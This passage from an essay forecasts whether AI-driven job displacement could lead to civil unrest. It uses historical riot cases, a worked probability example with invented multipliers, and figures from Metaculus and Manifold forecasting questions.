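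Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organisations will change more slowly and that this will determine how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a faster way to test drugs. They also doubt that AI is close to doing open-ended research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They don't think the effects of AI will be small, though. When Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a "normal" technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they used the same term for electricity and the internet.

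The economist Guy Berger holds a similar view in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026). He predicts a long series of transitions over years and probably decades, some of them rapid, in which affected workers often take pay cuts. He expects no lasting mass unemployment, and more disruption within jobs than between them.

The employment record so far favours the slower view. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in July 2026, although its chief executive had warned of huge white-collar job losses. AI had by then been improving fast for several years. But Lifland and colleagues' forecast is about systems that don't exist yet, so this is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

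Faster deployment would change the forecast even if it made no single group of workers more likely to riot. Suppose that 20 occupations eventually lose most of their work, and that each has a 30% chance of violent protest, the middle of the historical range, so that there are six outbreaks on average. If the job losses were spread over 30 years, the country would have an average of one outbreak every five years, and its police and politicians could deal with each in turn. If the losses all came within three years, there would be two outbreaks a year. Outbreaks that close together could also set each other off, as riots in neighbouring parishes did in 1830.

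Unrest could in turn slow AI down. Kapoor and colleagues list political pushback among the factors that limit AI's impact, and campaigns have already delayed many data centres. Very fast displacement and serious unrest are therefore less likely to continue together for years than the likelihood of each alone would suggest, unless the government is determined to press ahead with deployment.

### A worked forecast

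In this example, an imaginary country has major unrest in one year out of ten. A forecaster considers three scenarios for 2028 to 2032 and guesses how much each would multiply that yearly risk. All the numbers are invented, except for one from Lifland and colleagues.

- Slow displacement: threatened occupations shrink over decades, mainly because employers hire fewer beginners. The risk rises by a tenth (× 1.1).
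- Fast displacement: several large occupations lose most of their jobs within ten years. The risk rises by half (× 1.5).
- Very fast displacement: most office jobs disappear within two or three years. The risk triples (× 3).

If the forecaster gives these scenarios chances of 70%, 25% and 5%, the chance of major unrest in a given year is

10% × (0.70 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 3) = 10% × 1.295 ≈ 13%

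AI accounts for only about 3 of those 13 percentage points. If major unrest did break out, the chance that it would not have happened without AI would be about 23% (2.95 ÷ 12.95), so a single year of unrest would do little to confirm the forecast.

Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can still give very different weights to fast displacement, because they disagree about how quickly employers will replace staff. The middle of Lifland and colleagues' range is a 50% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028. Someone who thinks there would then be a 60% chance of employers replacing most of their office staff within two or three years gets a 30% chance of very fast displacement (0.5 × 0.6). Someone who accepts the same 50% but expects organisations to change slowly might put the second probability at 2%, which gives 1%.

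| Forecaster's view | Slow | Fast | Very fast | Major unrest in a given year | At least once in five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI has no effect on unrest | – | – | – | 10% | 41% |
| Organisations change slowly | 90% | 9% | 1% | 12% | 46% |
| In between | 70% | 25% | 5% | 13% | 49% |
| Employers replace staff quickly | 30% | 40% | 30% | 18% | 60% |

The last column assumes that the country stays in one scenario for all five years and that unrest in one year doesn't affect the next.

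The multipliers are the weakest part of this forecast. Changing the multiplier for very fast displacement from 3 to 6 raises the bottom row from 18% to 27% a year but leaves the "organisations change slowly" row at 12%. Uncertainty about how people would react to very fast displacement therefore matters much less to someone who is confident that displacement will be slow.

Multiplying the probability of unrest can also give impossible results in unstable countries, where the risk is already high. Tripling a 40% risk gives 120%. It's better to multiply the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3, which triple to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

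### Why the doubling in 1830 is the wrong multiplier

Parishes with a recorded threshing machine were about twice as likely to riot in 1830, but recorded machines can account for only about 5% of the parishes that rioted. The multiplier for the whole country would therefore be barely above 1, not 2.

A national forecast also estimates something different, usually the chance of any major unrest at all. In a hypothetical country of 1,000 districts, each with an independent 0.1% chance per year of a riot large enough to count, the chance of at least one such riot in a year is 63%. If a new technology doubles the risk in 100 of the districts, the national chance rises to 67%. If it doubles the risk in every district, the national chance rises only to 86%, well short of double.

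AI is closer to the case where every district is affected, because office work is nearly everywhere. Riots also spread from place to place, so the districts aren't independent, and the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

The comparison also covers only one exceptional period. The doubling helps to show which parishes were most likely to riot then, but not whether England would have been calm without threshing machines. In a good year, labourers hardly rioted anywhere, so even double the risk would have meant few riots.

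### Is the past any guide?

Some people think that AI is too different from earlier technologies for any of this history to matter. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into steps, describes two speakers who hold this view. They argue that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, but that AI will do the opposite because it extends to thinking itself, and that this will cause serious social harm. A third speaker goes further, arguing that an economy that no longer needs average workers will abandon them, and that people with no stake in the system will push it towards revolution or authoritarian rule.

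A reader commenting on the Transformer essay about the AI backlash gives a reason the pattern might break. A scribe who lost his job to the printing press could still find other work that required thinking. AI replaces the thinking, and it can also move into the industries that used to take in displaced workers, so Engels' pause might never end.

This is a strong argument against relying on a recovery in total employment. It's a much weaker argument for predicting unrest, since the hand spinners had almost no other work to turn to and most of them stayed quiet. The step from abandoned workers to revolution has the least evidence, because none of the fourteen displacements led to a revolution. If the past is no guide, it can't support a confident prediction of either revolt or calm, so the forecaster should widen the range in both directions.

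Transformer predicts that opposition to AI will be loud but will fail. It argues that the Luddites lost because many more people gained from cheap cloth than lost work to the machines. Parliament passed the laws against machine-breaking by overwhelming majorities. Transformer expects AI to upset law students as the machines upset the Luddites, but most people to benefit from lower legal fees. It adds that workers have very rarely blocked a new technology permanently.

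That argument depends on the winners outnumbering the losers, which was true when machines threatened croppers or scribes but is less clearly true of a technology that affects a third of all job tasks. A bookkeeper who uses AI to save money on a lawyer may soon lose her own job to it. Transformer admits that the threatened groups are a larger part of the population than ever before and have outsized influence over politics and the media, and that the gap before compensation arrives could be longer than in the industrial revolution, or "maybe unbridgeable".

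Even if Transformer is right, it predicts only whether the technology will spread, not whether there will be unrest. The Luddites and the Wapping printers both failed to stop new technology, but there was serious unrest both times. A forecaster who expects AI to spread despite resistance shouldn't conclude that it will do so peacefully.

Unrest might also come before the job losses. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over the economy and nobody organises against it. He argues that people act on what they expect, as in a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause more disruption than the AI itself. He does not estimate how likely this mechanism is. The Northampton bootmakers' strike of 1857 shows that it can happen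 on a small scale. However, in experiments, reading forecasts about AI barely changed people's politics.

### What should change the forecast

Dismissals of experienced staff should raise a forecast of unrest more than a fall in recruitment does, because graduates who were never hired are harder to organise, as were the young men who never became bootmakers. Several large occupations shrinking in the same year would be a worse sign than one shrinking quickly. If most of those who lose their jobs find work at similar pay within a year or two, the forecast should come down, even if the number of dismissals is high.

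*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that institutions may already be badly damaged by the time job displacement shows up in tax receipts, demand for social services or political anger. Payroll records and job advertisements should give earlier warning.

Food prices and government budget plans are both worth watching. Food prices help predict unrest of every kind, and the most worrying budget plans are those that would cut spending by more than 3% of GDP. If Hobsbawm was right about slumps, the risk of unrest would be high in the first recession after most offices have adopted AI.

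Another warning sign would be people who had lost work to AI joining the protests against data centres in large numbers. So far the protesters are mostly neighbours. A deal like the longshoremen's, which guaranteed pay to displaced workers, would be a reason to lower the forecast, at least for a few years.

Forecasting websites host a few relevant questions. Metaculus' *Will there be major civil unrest or rioting in America before 2031?* (2023) stood at 70% in both October 2025 and June 2026. An older Metaculus question, *Will the US see a large-scale riot*, covered the summer of 2024 and resolved as "no". Metaculus also asks about office employment. Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* is a small play-money market.

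| Question | Latest value found | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major civil unrest or rioting in the US before 2031 (Metaculus, about 80 forecasters) | 70% | June 2026 |
| Second US civil war before 2031 (Metaculus, about 800 forecasters) | 5% | June 2026 |
| US employment in finance and professional services falls by over 1% in any month before 2030 (Metaculus, 11 forecasters) | 6% | June 2026 |
| Attack on a data centre to oppose AI by 2030 (Manifold) | 89% | April 2026 |

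A 70% chance over the four and a half years to the end of 2030 is a bit under 24% a year, if the risk is constant. In October 2025, with more than five years to go, the same 70% meant about 21% a year, so the unchanged forecast implies a small rise in annual risk. The question isn't specific to AI, and a riot over policing or an election might well resolve it.

The employment question could resolve "no" despite a severe fall in employment. A drop of 0.8% every month would add up to about 9% in a year without triggering a "yes". Its 6% figure also predates the November forecasts from the AI Futures Project. The Manifold question could resolve "yes" too easily, because one person acting alone could settle it, and even an attack that guards stopped before any equipment was damaged would count.

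None of these questions covers whether people who lose their jobs to AI will strike or riot. A conditional question would be better. If American employment in finance and professional services falls by 10% within two years, will the IMF's index record a major event in the United States the year after? Forecasters could then answer the same question for the case where employment holds steady. Dividing the first probability by the second would give a multiplier for the worked forecast, provided that forecasters allowed for anything else, such as a financial crisis, that might cause both the job losses and the unrest. AI systems could soon answer such questions cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that they already match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that it is still unknown whether they can make good conditional forecasts.
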